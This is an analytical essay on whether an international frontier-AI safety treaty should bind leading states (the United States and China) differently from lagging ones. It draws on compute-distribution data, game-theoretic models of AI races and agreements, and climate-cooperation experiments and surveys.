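# Differentiated obligations for frontier AI between leading and lagging states

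## What it means to bind leading and lagging states differently

A differentiated obligation is a treaty duty that differs from one party to another. States have had such duties for decades. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, five states keep nuclear weapons for now and all the others promise not to acquire them. Under climate law, states have "common but differentiated responsibilities", meaning that they all share a duty but owe different amounts. Members of the World Trade Organization give developing countries "special and differential treatment", which means lighter duties, more time or help with compliance. Companies in the United States and China build almost all of the most capable AI systems and most countries build none, so anyone who drafts an international AI safety regime must decide whether leading and lagging states should have the same obligations.

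Lagging states, whose developers do not build the most capable systems, fear that safety rules will lock in today's ranking. Latecomers would have to apply for licences that the leaders did not need when they trained their models. Cai and Guan (2026) complain in *The Differentiated Global South* that rules on models, chips, data flows and safety testing have multiplied faster than the technology has spread. Few of the countries affected by those rules helped write them. UNCTAD, the UN's trade and development body, counted 118 countries, mostly in the Global South, that belonged to none of seven major AI governance initiatives (*Technology and Innovation Report 2025*, 2025). That count dates from 2024, and some of the seven initiatives came from clubs of rich countries such as the G7, so it mostly reflects which countries were invited. The UN has since set up its own scientific panel and dialogue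 on AI.

Leading states worry about accepting rules that their rivals escape. Safety testing takes time, disclosure reveals methods, and a limit on training can keep a company from building its next product. If only Washington or only Beijing accepted such rules, the lead would shift to the other without reducing the danger. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, put the gap at up to nine months, so a rule that delayed only American releases by nine months could use up the whole lead. Leading states also worry about lagging states, because a company might move its work to a country with no rules, a problem known as leakage. Exempting lagging states would answer their complaint but create a loophole that leading states would object to, while binding everyone alike would close the loophole but leave the complaint unanswered.

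### Frontier AI and the chips behind it

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time and those close to them in capability. "General-purpose" separates them from systems that do one job, such as reading eye scans. A modern model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, which a computer adjusts repeatedly during training until the model predicts its data well. The total number of arithmetic operations this takes is the model's training compute, usually written as a power of ten. For example, 10^26 operations is a 1 followed by 26 zeros.

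Ordinary processors would take far too long over this. AI chips do huge numbers of simple multiplications in parallel, and they cost tens of thousands of dollars each, according to *Topic Overview* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry. Analysts count capacity in "H100-equivalents", after a chip that Nvidia, the largest AI chip designer, released in 2022. An H100 can do roughly 10^15 training operations a second. A run of 10^26 operations would therefore occupy 10,000 of them for about 10^7 seconds, close to four months, if every chip ran at full speed. In practice chips run well below full speed, so a developer needs more of them or more time.

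That arithmetic is why training compute appeals to people who write rules. Ten thousand chips fill a building, draw megawatts of power and leave purchase records, while nobody can tell from outside how capable a model is. But compute is only a proxy for capability. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) reports that OLMo 3.1 Think 32B, an openly available model, has nearly 90 times fewer parameters than Grok 4 and does about as well on several benchmarks, purely through better selection and cleaning of its training data. Parameters and training compute are different measures that usually rise together, and a rule based on either can miss a developer who builds a capable model with less.

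### Who has the computing power and the models

Governments now have a shared account of how unevenly AI development is spread across countries. The UN General Assembly set up a scientific panel on AI in August 2025 and approved its forty members in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with 2 abstentions (South Centre, 2026). In its first report, a preliminary one published in July 2026, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) found that American institutions produced 59 notable AI models in 2025, Chinese institutions 35, and the rest of the world 13. The United States also held 75% of the computing power in the 500 largest known AI clusters, which are groups of chips wired together to work on one job. China held 15% and all other countries 10%. Private firms produced 91% of the notable models, so companies make many of the decisions about safeguards and release, while the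 parties to any treaty would be governments.

Newer estimates change the Chinese figure more than the American one. The panel's cluster shares match a count that Epoch AI dated to May 2025, and economists at the US Federal Reserve (2026) treat such Chinese figures as lower bounds because so little about China's machines is public. In October 2026 Epoch AI used customs records instead. Its *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that 72% of the AI compute that came into use since 2022 went to the United States and about 10% to China, including chips that China makes itself. China's share is nearer 18% by number of chips, many of which are weaker models, according to 何 (2026), who reported on the same research in *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距*. The American share of new compute in the first half of 2026 was 78%.

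Smuggling adds to the uncertainty. Epoch AI estimated that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents had been smuggled into China through 2025, with a median of 660,000, or about a third of China's total. The estimate of the American share of AI compute, around three quarters, looks reliable. China's share is much less certain, and all other countries together have perhaps a tenth to a fifth.

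Knowing where every chip is would not settle who should be responsible for a model. Customers rent computing power over the internet, so a machine's location does not determine who uses it, as *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) cautions about its dataset. Most frontier developers do not own the chips they train on, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned an estimated 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. One training run can involve a developer in one state, a chip owner in another and a data centre in a third, so a treaty would have to specify which of them carries the duty.

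"Lagging" also covers a wide range of states, since it includes any state whose developers do not build frontier AI, whatever its income. By the count Cai and Guan use, Germany has roughly 500 data centres, all of Africa about 260, and the United States more than 4,400. They argue that India, Brazil and the United Arab Emirates have room to bargain that Fiji lacks, and they doubt that the Global South will act as a bloc any time soon. Some places with no frontier developer supply something that every frontier developer needs. The Dutch firm ASML makes the machines that print the most advanced chips, and the Taiwanese firm TSMC makes the chips. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI lists both among suppliers with 80% or more of their world market. A concession designed for "lagging states" as a single group would go to the Netherlands as well as to Fiji.

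### How duties can differ, and what the difference hangs on

Treaty drafters can vary a duty's content (what a state must do), its timing (when the duty starts, including any grace period), the support a state receives, or the enforcement (what follows a breach). They must also decide what determines which terms apply to a state. This can be membership in a named group or a measurable activity, such as a training run above a set size (a compute threshold).

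| What differs | Hangs on a named group | Hangs on a measurable activity |
|---|---|---|
| Content | The United States and China let inspectors test each new frontier model; other states owe nothing | Any state that hosts a run above 10^26 operations lets inspectors test the resulting model |
| Timing | The duty binds developing countries ten years after it binds the rest | The duty binds a state two years after its first run above the threshold |
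| Support | Developing countries receive free computing time and training for their inspectors | A common fund pays for inspections of a state's first three runs above the threshold |
| Enforcement | Only the named leaders lose access to chips after a breach | The penalty grows with the size of the undeclared run |

A list of names makes it certain which states have the duties, but the list goes out of date, and the states on it may have to agree to any change. A threshold applies the same rule to every state, though in practice it would fall almost entirely on the United States and China. In a chart of Epoch AI's database from August 2026, Poleg found that these two countries account for nearly all the compute used to train frontier models. A state that reaches the threshold later takes on the duty without a new negotiation. Such a move from lighter to full duties is usually called graduation.

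Thresholds also have a weakness, which the growth of computing power makes worse. The world's stock of AI compute has grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022 and stands at 17.1 million H100-equivalents, according to Stanford HAI. At that rate it grows tenfold in about two years, so a run that uses 1% of the world's chips today would use 0.1% two years from now. A fixed threshold would gradually extend a rule meant for the leaders to mid-sized countries and university consortia, creating the barrier that lagging states feared. Raising the threshold in step with the frontier would keep the rule limited to the leaders, but it would no longer cover models as capable as those that seemed to need testing two years earlier.

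### Heavier duties on the strong, prohibitions on the weak

People use "differentiation" for two arrangements that have little in common politically. In one, leading states must do more than others, such as opening their models to testing, reporting their training runs, and paying for other countries' inspectors. In the other, leading states carry on as before while other states lose an option. The two can be distinguished by who must behave differently on the day the treaty starts.

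American export controls on AI chips are the closest thing in AI to a prohibition on lagging states. But the United States imposes them unilaterally, not under a treaty, and their main target is China, which counts as a leading state under the definition used here. The controls do constrain Chinese chipmaking. Epoch AI expects Huawei, the Chinese chip designer, to produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, and says the controls have blocked Huawei's most important ways to grow. Lagging states may well think of controls like these when they hear the word "differentiated".

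The wording of a rule does not always show which arrangement it creates. For example, a rule might ban training any model with more than a certain amount of compute. If the limit equals the largest training run so far, the leaders have to stop scaling up while others are still allowed to reach the limit, so the gap narrows. If the limit is lower and owners can keep their existing models, the same ban freezes the ranking. Licensing can also freeze the ranking, even without a compute limit. A safety audit that costs every applicant the same is a small expense for a company with hundreds of thousands of chips, but it may be enough to stop a newcomer.

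### Four questions for any proposal

An account of who bears the burden of an obligation should count delay and lost options as well as money. It should also look beyond the governments that sign, since most of the burden falls on companies. Fiji would give up very little today by promising never to attempt a frontier training run, while India or the United Arab Emirates would give up a good deal more.

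Under a closed list, a party's position as a leading or lagging state cannot change, however much circumstances do. Under a threshold it can, but a lagging state moves up only by building the kind of system the regime exists to restrain. A proposal should also provide for a leading state that falls behind.

The third question is what lagging states get in return. Cai and Guan want "capability provision" more than representation: the means to evaluate models, regulate what the state buys, build datasets and get computing power. The UN panel has since added options. In a November 2026 brief, summarised in Xinhua's *Frontier models not only route to AI capacity* (2026), it argued that countries can use existing systems, adapt open models or build narrower ones of their own. That makes a bargain easier to accept, because a state that can benefit without frontier training gives up less by forgoing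 it. But a sceptical minister could read it as advice to settle for second best. Access alone is also a weak offer. According to UNIN's *Thematic Brief on AI Capacity-Building*, a UN summary of the same brief, models perform much worse in many underrepresented languages, and in some of them users can bypass the safety protections more easily.

A lagging state cannot retaliate in kind if a leader skips its inspections or withdraws its help, so the form of the help matters a great deal. A company can quickly cut off access to a model on its own servers, but it cannot recall an open-weight model, whose parameters users have already downloaded. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI counts this as an advantage for the recipient's sovereignty, but notes that users can remove the safeguards and the developer can neither monitor for misuse nor intervene. The panel expects national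 security concerns to keep the most powerful models restricted in any case. Trained inspectors and local datasets are also hard to take back and far less dangerous to share, but they take years to build up, and few governments would accept them as a fair exchange for access to frontier models.

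## What formal models say about unequal duties

No one can force a state to sign a treaty, so a model of unequal duties starts with the terms on which each state would sign. A state joins when its benefit from the agreement, minus the burden of its own duties, plus any transfer it receives, exceeds the value of staying out. Economists call this the participation condition. Each term can differ between a leading and a lagging state, including the value of staying out.

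Suppose a safety agreement is worth 20 to a leading state and its duties cost 12, for a net gain of 8. The same agreement is worth 4 to a lagging state, and equal duties would cost it 9 because it has to build an inspectorate from nothing. If each state gets zero without an agreement, the lagging state refuses to sign because it would lose 5.

The laggard joins if its duty is lightened to cost it 2, or if the leader transfers 6 to it. Any transfer between 5 and 8 leaves neither side worse off than with no deal. The lighter duty doesn't reduce the leader's gain as long as the laggard's activity is harmless. If the exempt laggard builds a frontier industry and becomes a rival, the leader's restraint produces less safety. The leader's gain falls to 10 while its duties still cost 12, so it leaves. A graduation rule that ends the exemption once the laggard trains frontier models restores the leader's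 gain to 20.

| Terms | Leader's net gain | Laggard's net gain | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal duties | 20 − 12 = 8 | 4 − 9 = −5 | Laggard refuses |
| Lighter duty for the laggard | 20 − 12 = 8 | 4 − 2 = 2 | Both join |
| Equal duties, transfer of 6 | 20 − 12 − 6 = 2 | 4 − 9 + 6 = 1 | Both join |
| Exempt laggard becomes a rival | 10 − 12 = −2 | 13 − 2 = 11 | Leader leaves |
| Laggard graduates to full duties | 20 − 12 = 8 | 13 − 9 = 4 | Both stay |

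In the last two rows, the agreement is worth 13 to the laggard, up from 4. A state with its own frontier developers has more to fear from an unrestrained rival, so the agreement is plausibly worth more to it. If the value stayed at 4, the laggard would leave as soon as it graduated. A graduation test therefore works best when it tracks something that also increases the state's own interest in the agreement, as building frontier models does and a rise in national income may not.

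The example also assumed that an outsider gets nothing, which favors the treaty. If the leader would restrain itself anyway, the laggard might get 3 of its 4 in benefits without signing. The lighter duty leaves it with only 2, which is no longer enough to make it sign, and the transfer has to rise to 8, which uses up the leader's whole surplus.

### Treaties with no one to enforce them

Scott Barrett's *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (1994) deals with free riding of this kind. No third party can enforce a treaty, so its terms have to make members want to stay. In the usual version of the model, which *Self-enforcing regional vaccination agreements* sets out for infectious disease, countries first decide whether to join and then choose how much to do. The agreement is stable when no member wants to leave and no outsider wants to join. Members do more as their number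 grows, so when a country leaves, the others cut back, which hurts the country that left. Cutting back also hurts the remaining members, which limits how hard they will punish. Barrett found that such agreements can do little when many countries share the resource.

Frontier AI is a fairly easy case on that count, because the United States and China do nearly all the training that a treaty would restrict. The case gets harder as the regime covers more states. In the example above, the leader has a surplus of 8, so it can pay one laggard to accept full duties, but not two. With a hundred lagging states, lighter duties are the only concession it can offer to all of them.

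Barrett (2008) argued in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement* that a treaty must simultaneously attract members, get them to comply, and require a real change in behaviour, and that fixing free-riding in one of these areas usually moves it to another. Exempting lagging states is a clear example, since it gains members by requiring less of them.

Exemptions can undermine a rule through leakage. In climate economics, when only some countries cut emissions, carbon-intensive industries gain an advantage in the others, whose emissions rise. For AI, customers could switch to a supplier in an exempt state even if no developer moved its training there. Barrett described two trade remedies. A border adjustment taxes imports and refunds exporters by the amount the domestic rule costs, so firms gain nothing by moving. This removes leakage, but countries can still free-ride. A blunt trade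 sanction is meant to force countries to join, ideally through the threat alone.

Both remedies can be applied to AI, with difficulties. A border adjustment requires officials to know how a product was made, and they can learn little about a model's training from the finished model. Requiring every model sold in a market to pass the same tests, wherever its developer trained it, would be simpler but would not cover models that nobody sells. Barrett's warnings that harsher threats are usually less believable and that sanctions enforcing an unfair agreement may start a trade war both apply to blunt sanctions, such as cutting off chips.

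The ozone treaty avoided these problems. Its members banned trade in the restricted chemicals with outsiders, and the threat was believable because carrying it out would have reduced the members' own leakage. Rich countries also paid into a fund that covered developing countries' compliance costs. An AI sanction would likewise need to leave the states imposing it better off. Even then, Barrett and Dannenberg (2019), in *Coercive Trade Agreements for Supplying Global Public Goods*, showed that tying trade to a shared goal produces at best a coordination game, in which each state's best choice depends on what it expects the others to do.

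### Sharing technology in return for restraint

The participation condition treats the value of staying out as a given number. In a technology race it depends on how far behind a state is, and Stafford and Trager (2022), in *The IAEA Solution*, worked out how. Their model has two states, one of them ahead by some number of discoveries. The same things happen in every period:

1. Each state decides whether to pay for research.
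2. A state that does research may make a discovery. It may also cause a failure, such as an accident with a new system, that hurts both states.
3. Any new discovery may turn out to be "transformative AI", which ends the race. Nobody knows beforehand how many discoveries that will take.
4. If the race goes on, the state that is ahead chooses how much of its extra knowledge to hand over.

The states split the benefit of knowledge that both have, and the leader keeps all the benefit of knowledge that only it has. The winner of the race receives a benefit in every later period and the loser suffers a loss.

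Without an agreement, the two states race, either to the end or until one falls so far behind that it drops out. They can instead agree that the laggard will stop its research and the leader will hand over one older discovery each time it makes a new one, which keeps the gap between them constant. If either side cheats, both return to racing permanently. Under the agreement, the leader is sure to win, and the laggard gets a growing stock of knowledge without doing research. Both also suffer fewer failures, because only the leader experiments and it shares only what it has already tested.

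Whether the leader and the laggard strike this bargain depends on the gap between them. In one worked case, each discovery is worth 0.9 a period, research costs 1, winning is worth 1 and losing is worth −4. With a gap of one discovery, the laggard prefers to race because it has a good chance of overtaking. With a gap of two, both accept. With a gap of three or more, the leader refuses because it will probably win without sharing. Stafford and Trager call this the Goldilocks effect. It appears when ordinary AI advances are valuable enough that a laggard would keep researching however far behind it was. When they are worth less, a distant laggard gives up, usually without receiving anything.

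High stakes make this bargain easier to reach. When Stafford and Trager cut the penalty for losing from 4 to 1, the laggard would settle whatever the size of the gap, but the leader no longer feared losing enough to make the concessions a settlement required.

This result is unfavorable to most lagging states, because in the model the leader shares to remove a threat, and a state with no prospect of frontier AI poses none. The exception is a state whose own experiments could cause failures that spill across borders, which gives the leader a reason to share however far behind that state is. The "laggard" that fits the model best is a close runner-up, which today would be China, itself a leading state.

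Stafford and Trager also explain why sharing knowledge with the laggard can work where paying it cash fails. If the leader pays the laggard to stop, the gap keeps growing until the laggard is too far behind to be a threat, and the leader stops paying. Expecting this, the laggard would resume the race shortly before that day, so the leader would stop paying earlier still, and by the same reasoning the deal fails from the start. Sharing knowledge keeps the gap constant, so the laggard can still threaten to race. Cash fails when discoveries come quickly but transformative AI is a long way off, though for some parameter values only cash works.

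They also mention, but do not model, an option in which the laggard uses the leader's systems over the internet without learning how they work. This looks closer to a cash payment, because the laggard gains no ability to resume the race if the leader ends the service. A commitment to provide such access would need some other guarantee behind it.

### When help to a laggard makes a race safer

In that bargain the laggard gives up research in return for help. Help without such a condition can make a race more or less dangerous. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) examines which effect it has, using a model of two states racing to deploy a risky technology. Each state has knowledge at level 1, 2 or 3, and in each period it has some chance of moving up a level. It also chooses whether to deploy the technology and how powerful a version to deploy, up to the limit of its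 knowledge. Deploying at that limit carries a high risk of a disaster that hurts both states. Deploying one level below it carries a lower risk, and a state at level 3 runs no risk.

In a disaster, each side has a loss of 1. Otherwise, the winner's loss is 0 and the loser's is between 0 and 1. The loser's loss is called enmity, and it represents how bad it is to see the other side win. A disaster is therefore always worse than defeat, but only slightly worse when enmity is high.

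Suppose the leader is at level 2 and the laggard at level 1. If the laggard deploys now, it has to use everything it knows, at the high risk. If it first catches up to level 2, it can get the same performance with a level to spare. So there are three cases:

- When enmity is high and the older technology works fairly well, a laggard gambles on it straight away. Helping it catch up lowers the chance of disaster.
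- When enmity is moderate or the older technology is weak, a laggard waits. If it catches up, both states deploy, so helping it raises the chance of disaster.
- When enmity is low enough, neither side deploys before it is safe, and help makes no difference to the danger.

The boundary of the last case depends on enmity multiplied by the chance that deploying the older technology ends the race, through victory or disaster. If the product is no more than twice the risk of a cautious deployment, nobody deploys early. For example, with a cautious risk of 1% and a 10% chance of ending the race, enmity has to be 0.2 or less.

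The most worrying laggard is therefore one that is behind but close enough to gamble on catching up. A state far from the frontier adds little danger, and help that leaves it far away adds little more. Help that takes it halfway to the frontier is risky. Stafford and colleagues found that in a three-state race, two leaders and one laggard can be the safest arrangement when enmity and the quality of the older technology are both intermediate.

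Sharing safety techniques can also backfire. In Stafford and colleagues' example with enmity at 0.3, both states always deploy at full power if each attempt carries less than about a 17% risk of disaster. Between 17% and 20% the laggard holds back, and above 20% the leader also waits. A safety improvement that cut the risk from 21% to 16% would therefore make a disaster more likely overall, because both states would stop holding back and deploy at full power. Larger improvements do reduce the danger. Stafford and colleagues do not conclude that outsiders should manage the gap between great powers. They suggest that reducing enmity may work better, and in their model it never makes things worse.

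### Models of AI agreements from 2025 and 2026

Newer models directly address agreements to pause or limit AI, and they differ on who should compensate whom. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), which concerns chips that could help verify an agreement, found that a leader with an 80% chance of winning the race may still prefer to join, under plausible assumptions about the value of victory and the risk of catastrophe. If the leader does not, the laggard could offer it concessions. A leader giving up a likely victory also has to prefer joining to staying out, though lagging states usually expect the leader to compensate them.

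Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, modelled a frontrunner and a laggard that each choose to race towards superintelligence or pause. They assumed racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe. If both sides think losing control would be bad enough, both pause. If neither does, both race, which is most likely when they are nearly level. In an intermediate case, each would pause if it trusted the other to do the same.

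The remaining case, called Subversion, comes closest in these models to a duty that only the leader carries. The frontrunner pauses because it fears catastrophe and expects to win even if it is careful. The laggard sees a small chance to overtake and keeps racing. The frontrunner would pause without a treaty, but its restraint does not stop the laggard's risky racing, so a treaty would have to change the laggard's choice.

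*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) quantifies a similar problem. In its scenario, the follower is six months behind but gets 81% of its initial progress from ideas that spread from the leader. If the leader stops, the follower loses that source of progress and needs 12 months to catch up. The inputs are illustrative, and some come from a published scenario of very fast AI progress, so the mechanism deserves more trust than the timing.

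In this model, a rule that binds only the leader can raise the total risk of catastrophe. Gan tested a cap on the leader's monthly risk and a rule that its researchers must work with older models. These cut the chance that the leader causes a catastrophe from 75% to 65% and 68% respectively, but raised the chance of a catastrophe from either country from 80% to 97% and 87%. Both rules slow the leader late in the race, when systems are most dangerous, and the follower, whose safety work is weaker, catches up. Risk therefore leaks to the follower even though no developer relocates. Other one-sided rules did better. When the leader put 5% of its computing power into capability research and 25% into safety throughout, the total risk was 41%. Whether a heavier duty on the leader backfires thus depends heavily on its form.

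Gan then modeled an agreement in which both states pause and pay for monitoring. Mutual restraint is worth 2.5 to each and a race is worth 1, so neither will spend more than 1.5 on monitoring. Secret progress is worth 3.2 to a state if its rival does not respond, so monitors need only a 32% chance of catching cheating in time to deter it. But the stock of chips keeps growing during the pause, which cuts the time a cheating follower would need to catch up from 12 months at the start to 5.7 months two years later. Monitoring must therefore get faster, which makes it more expensive, and after 18.9 months it costs more than either state gains from the agreement.

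Unequal stakes shorten this period. If the leader expects to hold 60% of the power after a race, instead of half, the agreement lasts only 2.9 months, because a follower that gains less from cooperating has more reason to cheat. Gan assumes that both states pay the same for monitoring. Under his equations, splitting the cost in proportion to each side's gain, so that the leader pays more, would extend the agreement to only about six months, because a smaller bill would get the follower to sign but barely change its reward for cheating.

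The type of help matters here too. A follower six months behind catches up in 4.4 months instead of 12 if it has as much computing power as the leader, and at Gan's baseline cost no agreement between them can then start. Chips for frontier training would therefore be bad compensation for a close rival. The best treaty in this model requires the follower to do as much safety research as the leader, which lengthens the agreement from 18.9 to 25.5 months.

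A lagging state may also respond in worse ways than racing. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) models a leading state that expects a decisive advantage over a weaker one. The weaker state may start a conflict preemptively because it fears that the leader will use this advantage against its sovereignty. The leader therefore wants to prove that it will hold back. Accepting a heavier duty could help if the duty requires sacrifice or is hard to undo, because a state that planned to exploit its lead would be less willing to accept it.

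### Known costs, visible compliance and single-minded states

These results depend on assumptions that real negotiators cannot make, such as that every state knows the others' costs. In the worked example, the laggard could claim that full duties cost it 11 instead of 9, and ask for a transfer of 8 when 6 would be enough. The leader has no easy way to check. Lighter duties have the same weakness, because every state near the cutoff for them has a reason to claim poverty or inexperience.

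States may also misjudge each other's capabilities. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2024) compares races in which capabilities are unknown, private or public. A state that overestimates its rival may put too much into capability and too little into safety. A state that learns it is far behind may give up, which lowers the risk. But openness can also raise the risk, so requiring leaders to report their training runs would not necessarily improve safety.

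Most models also assume that compliance is easier to observe than it would be in practice. Stafford and Trager relaxed this assumption and found that their bargain can survive even when the leader cannot see the laggard's research. This happens when transformative AI is far off or failures would do serious harm, because cheating is then not worthwhile. When the laggard cannot see the leader's discoveries, the leader can share one at fixed intervals, but a run of bad luck may leave it with nothing to share, which the laggard cannot distinguish from cheating. Gan counts only the money spent on monitoring, though he cites Coe and Vaynman, who argue that arms control is rare because the openness that proves compliance can also endanger a state's security. Including that risk would tighten his limits, probably more for the leader, which has more secrets to expose.

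The most doubtful assumption for AI is that a state acts as one person. The leader's cost of 12 would fall mainly on a few companies, while its gain of 20 would be spread over the whole population, so a treaty that passes the test for the country can still fail in its legislature. Roussel and colleagues list the separate interests of ruling parties among the limits of their model. In a lagging state, by contrast, a ministry that receives the transfer may sign gladly and leave local firms or universities to carry the duty.

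## What experiments and surveys say about accepting unequal burdens

In the models, a state signs any agreement that leaves it better off than staying out, however unequal the terms. But people sometimes reject an offer that would benefit them because the other side gets too much, or miss a deal that would suit everyone because nobody wants to contribute first. Researchers have studied both problems with laboratory games played for real money and with surveys that vary the terms of a hypothetical treaty. Most of this work concerns climate change, though a few recent surveys deal with AI.

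### Games with rich and poor players

The standard game is the collective-risk dilemma. Six players each start with some money and, in each of ten rounds, can put €0, €2 or €4 into a common fund. If the fund reaches €120, everyone keeps what they have left. Otherwise, they will probably lose that money. *Resource heterogeneity leads to unjust effort distribution in climate change mitigation* reports that in the original version, where every player started with €40, only about half the groups reached the target even when missing it meant a 90% chance of losing their remaining money.

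In *Inequality, communication, and the avoidance of disastrous climate change* (2011), Tavoni, Dannenberg and colleagues added inequality to the game. They put 240 students at the University of Magdeburg into 40 groups and set the chance of losing everything at 50%. A computer made the choices for the first three rounds. In half the groups it took €2 a round from every player. In the other half it took €4 a round from three players and nothing from the other three, so the "poor" had €28 and the "rich" had €40 when players began choosing for themselves in round 4. Every group's fund held €36 at that point. In half of the groups of each type, players could also announce how much they planned to give, once before round 4 and again after round 7, but these announcements were not binding.

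| Money at the start of the free rounds | Groups that reached the target without announcements | Groups that reached it with announcements |
|---|---|---|
| €34 for everyone | 5 of 10 | 7 of 10 |
| €40 for three players, €28 for three | 2 of 10 | 6 of 10 |

The unequal version is harder because of the participation condition. The group still needs €84, or €28 from each pair of one rich and one poor player. If no one pays, each player has an even chance of keeping their money, which is worth €20 on average to a rich player and €14 to a poor one. Equal payments of €14 therefore leave the rich with €26 but the poor with €14, which is no better than gambling. Both do better than gambling only if each rich player pays between €14 and €20 and each poor player pays the rest of the pair's €28. The three rich players could just reach the target alone by paying the maximum in every round, but each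 would have only €12 left and would do better to gamble.

In unequal groups that succeeded, rich and poor players had each paid about €20 by the end of the game, counting what the computer took, so the starting gap had disappeared. In unequal groups that failed, the rich had paid €12.83 on average and the poor €18.17. Unequal groups also wasted more money when they failed. Without announcements, they had paid in €15 more than equal groups that missed the target.

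Rich players gave more early on in groups that later succeeded. They gave an average of €3.17 in the first free round, compared with €2.06 in groups that failed, and €9.83 compared with €6.67 over the first three free rounds. Tavoni and colleagues concluded that early leadership by richer nations matters a great deal. But they did not make any rich player go first, so the early payments may partly reflect how cooperative the groups already were.

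The samples are also small. If inequality made no difference, a drop from five successes to two would still occur by chance about one time in six. *Communicating sentiment and outlook reverses inaction against collective risks* provides some support for the effect of announcements. It describes another game experiment in which communication improved results even in culturally mixed groups, although it had no effect on genuine free riders.

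After the game, 90% of the poor players and 62% of the rich ones agreed that the rich should have paid more in the free rounds. Since most of the rich accepted the principle, the two groups would mainly need to negotiate how much more the rich should pay.

The researchers who devised the game ran their own version with rich and poor players, using 57 groups. Rich players had €40 to spend and another €60 at stake, and poor players had €20 to spend and €30 at stake. If a group missed the €120 target, its players had a 90% chance of losing their stakes. Six poor players could reach the target only if each spent the full €20, and none of the eight all-poor groups reached it. All eight all-rich groups did, as did about 60% of the twelve mixed groups.

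The experimenters then added a deadline halfway through. If a group had not collected €60 by the end of round 5, it faced a 20% chance in each later round of losing a tenth of its money. With this deadline, three of nine poor groups reached the final target, as did two-thirds of the mixed groups, which was little changed from before. Rich players in the mixed groups gave more than those in all-rich groups, and they gave more when the poor had given less in the first half. They had not compensated like this without the early deadline. An AI treaty could likewise have leading states deliver something in the first year or two, such as money for inspectors, instead of making a promise about the distant future.

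Later experiments give less reason to expect rich players to compensate. *Resource heterogeneity* gave six players different sums, from €20 to €60, and found that they shared the effort unjustly. *When Fairness Is Not Enough* also reports that poorer players contributed disproportionately. A group can reach its target by relying on its poorer members to contribute more than their share, so a high success rate does not prove that poorer states would accept such a burden.

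All of these players were spending money an experimenter had just given them, whereas negotiators answer to governments and meet the same counterparts for years. The players in the 57 groups also came from rich Western societies, and the experimenters suspected that people from developing countries would contribute even less in the "poor" role.

A bigger problem with applying the game to AI is that contributions add up, so one player's extra €4 makes up for another's €0. That fits duties such as paying for inspections or safety research, but it fits restraint badly. An American company that cancels a dangerous training run does not make a Chinese company's run safer, and under Gan's assumptions it can increase the total risk. The players in the game also could not overtake each other.

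### What voters want from a climate treaty

Bechtel and Scheve (2012), in *Public Support for Global Climate Cooperation*, used a conjoint experiment to test whole packages of treaty terms. In the summer of 2012 they surveyed 2,000 people each in France, Germany and the United Kingdom, and 2,500 in the United States. Each person compared four pairs of climate agreements and chose between the two in each pair. The researchers set the agreements' features at random and independently of one another, so they could work out how much each feature raised or lowered support.

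Cost mattered most. An agreement that cost 1% of GDP was 10 percentage points less likely to be chosen than one that cost 0.5%, and support kept falling at about the same rate as costs rose. For an American household, 1% of GDP meant $107 a month. Respondents also preferred agreements with more members: raising the number of participating countries from 20 to 80 added 9 points, and raising it to 160 added 15.

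The least popular way to share the costs was "only rich countries pay". Every other rule drew about 5 to 7 points more support, including payment in proportion to current emissions, payment in proportion to past emissions, and a rule that rich countries pay more than poor ones. Judging by how sharply American support fell with cost, that gap is about as large as the effect of adding roughly $30 to $40 to a household's monthly cost. Each agreement stated the household's cost separately, so respondents were reacting to the principle as well as to their own cost.

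The result for past emissions is the most useful one for AI. Rich countries caused most past emissions, so making countries pay for past emissions would charge nearly the same countries nearly the same amounts as making only rich countries pay. Respondents still preferred the rule based on past emissions, which tied payment to conduct. This favours a compute threshold over a list of named states, even if both would bind the same two countries today. Bechtel and Scheve are more cautious, because the rule that rich countries pay more was just as popular without mentioning emissions. They suggest that developing countries may have to contribute something for an agreement to seem fair.

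This is a reason for treaty designers to give every state a small duty rather than exempt lagging states completely. It would take a state with no frontier developer almost no effort to promise to report any large training run on its territory, and the state would then count as a participant. But the survey covered four rich countries with long histories of high emissions, so it doesn't show whether voters in India or Kenya would see a token duty as fair or as a first step towards heavier ones.

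Enforcement had smaller effects. A light sanction for missing targets made an agreement more popular than no sanction, though the effect was clear only in France and Germany. Medium and high sanctions cut support by 2 and 5 points. People preferred monitoring by an independent commission to governments monitoring themselves. Monitoring by the United Nations or Greenpeace put off people who were lukewarm about climate cooperation, perhaps because they expected these organizations to push for deeper cuts.

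Respondents who supported climate cooperation in general cared more than twice as much about the number of member countries as those who did not. People who matched others' generosity in a small gift-card game cared a little under twice as much as those who did not. Both groups seem to want their own country to take part only if others do. *Improving public support for climate action through multilateralism*, which reports a 2019 experiment with 2,000 people each in France, Germany and the United Kingdom, suggests that people are likewise more willing to support a domestic carbon tax if other countries adopt one too.

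### Surveys on AI agreements

No survey experiment on AI appears to have randomly varied which states an agreement binds, whether China or the United States takes part, or whether poorer states are exempt. Two large experiments are close enough to be relevant.

Gallego, Kuo and Raviv, in *Mass Politics of Global AI Governance*, surveyed 45,135 people in China, Germany, India, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States in mid-2024. The proposals they tested varied in how many of the world's 195 countries took part (40, 80, 120 or 160), who wrote them, how they would be enforced and which AI risk they covered. Respondents most strongly preferred broad participation. They also liked some form of enforcement, and across countries they preferred a proposal led by the UN to one led by the United States, China, the EU, or India and Brazil together. The preference for UN leadership is encouraging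 for lagging states that want a say in drafting. But respondents who saw "160 countries" could not tell whether China was one of them, and for an AI treaty that matters far more than whether the total is 120 or 160.

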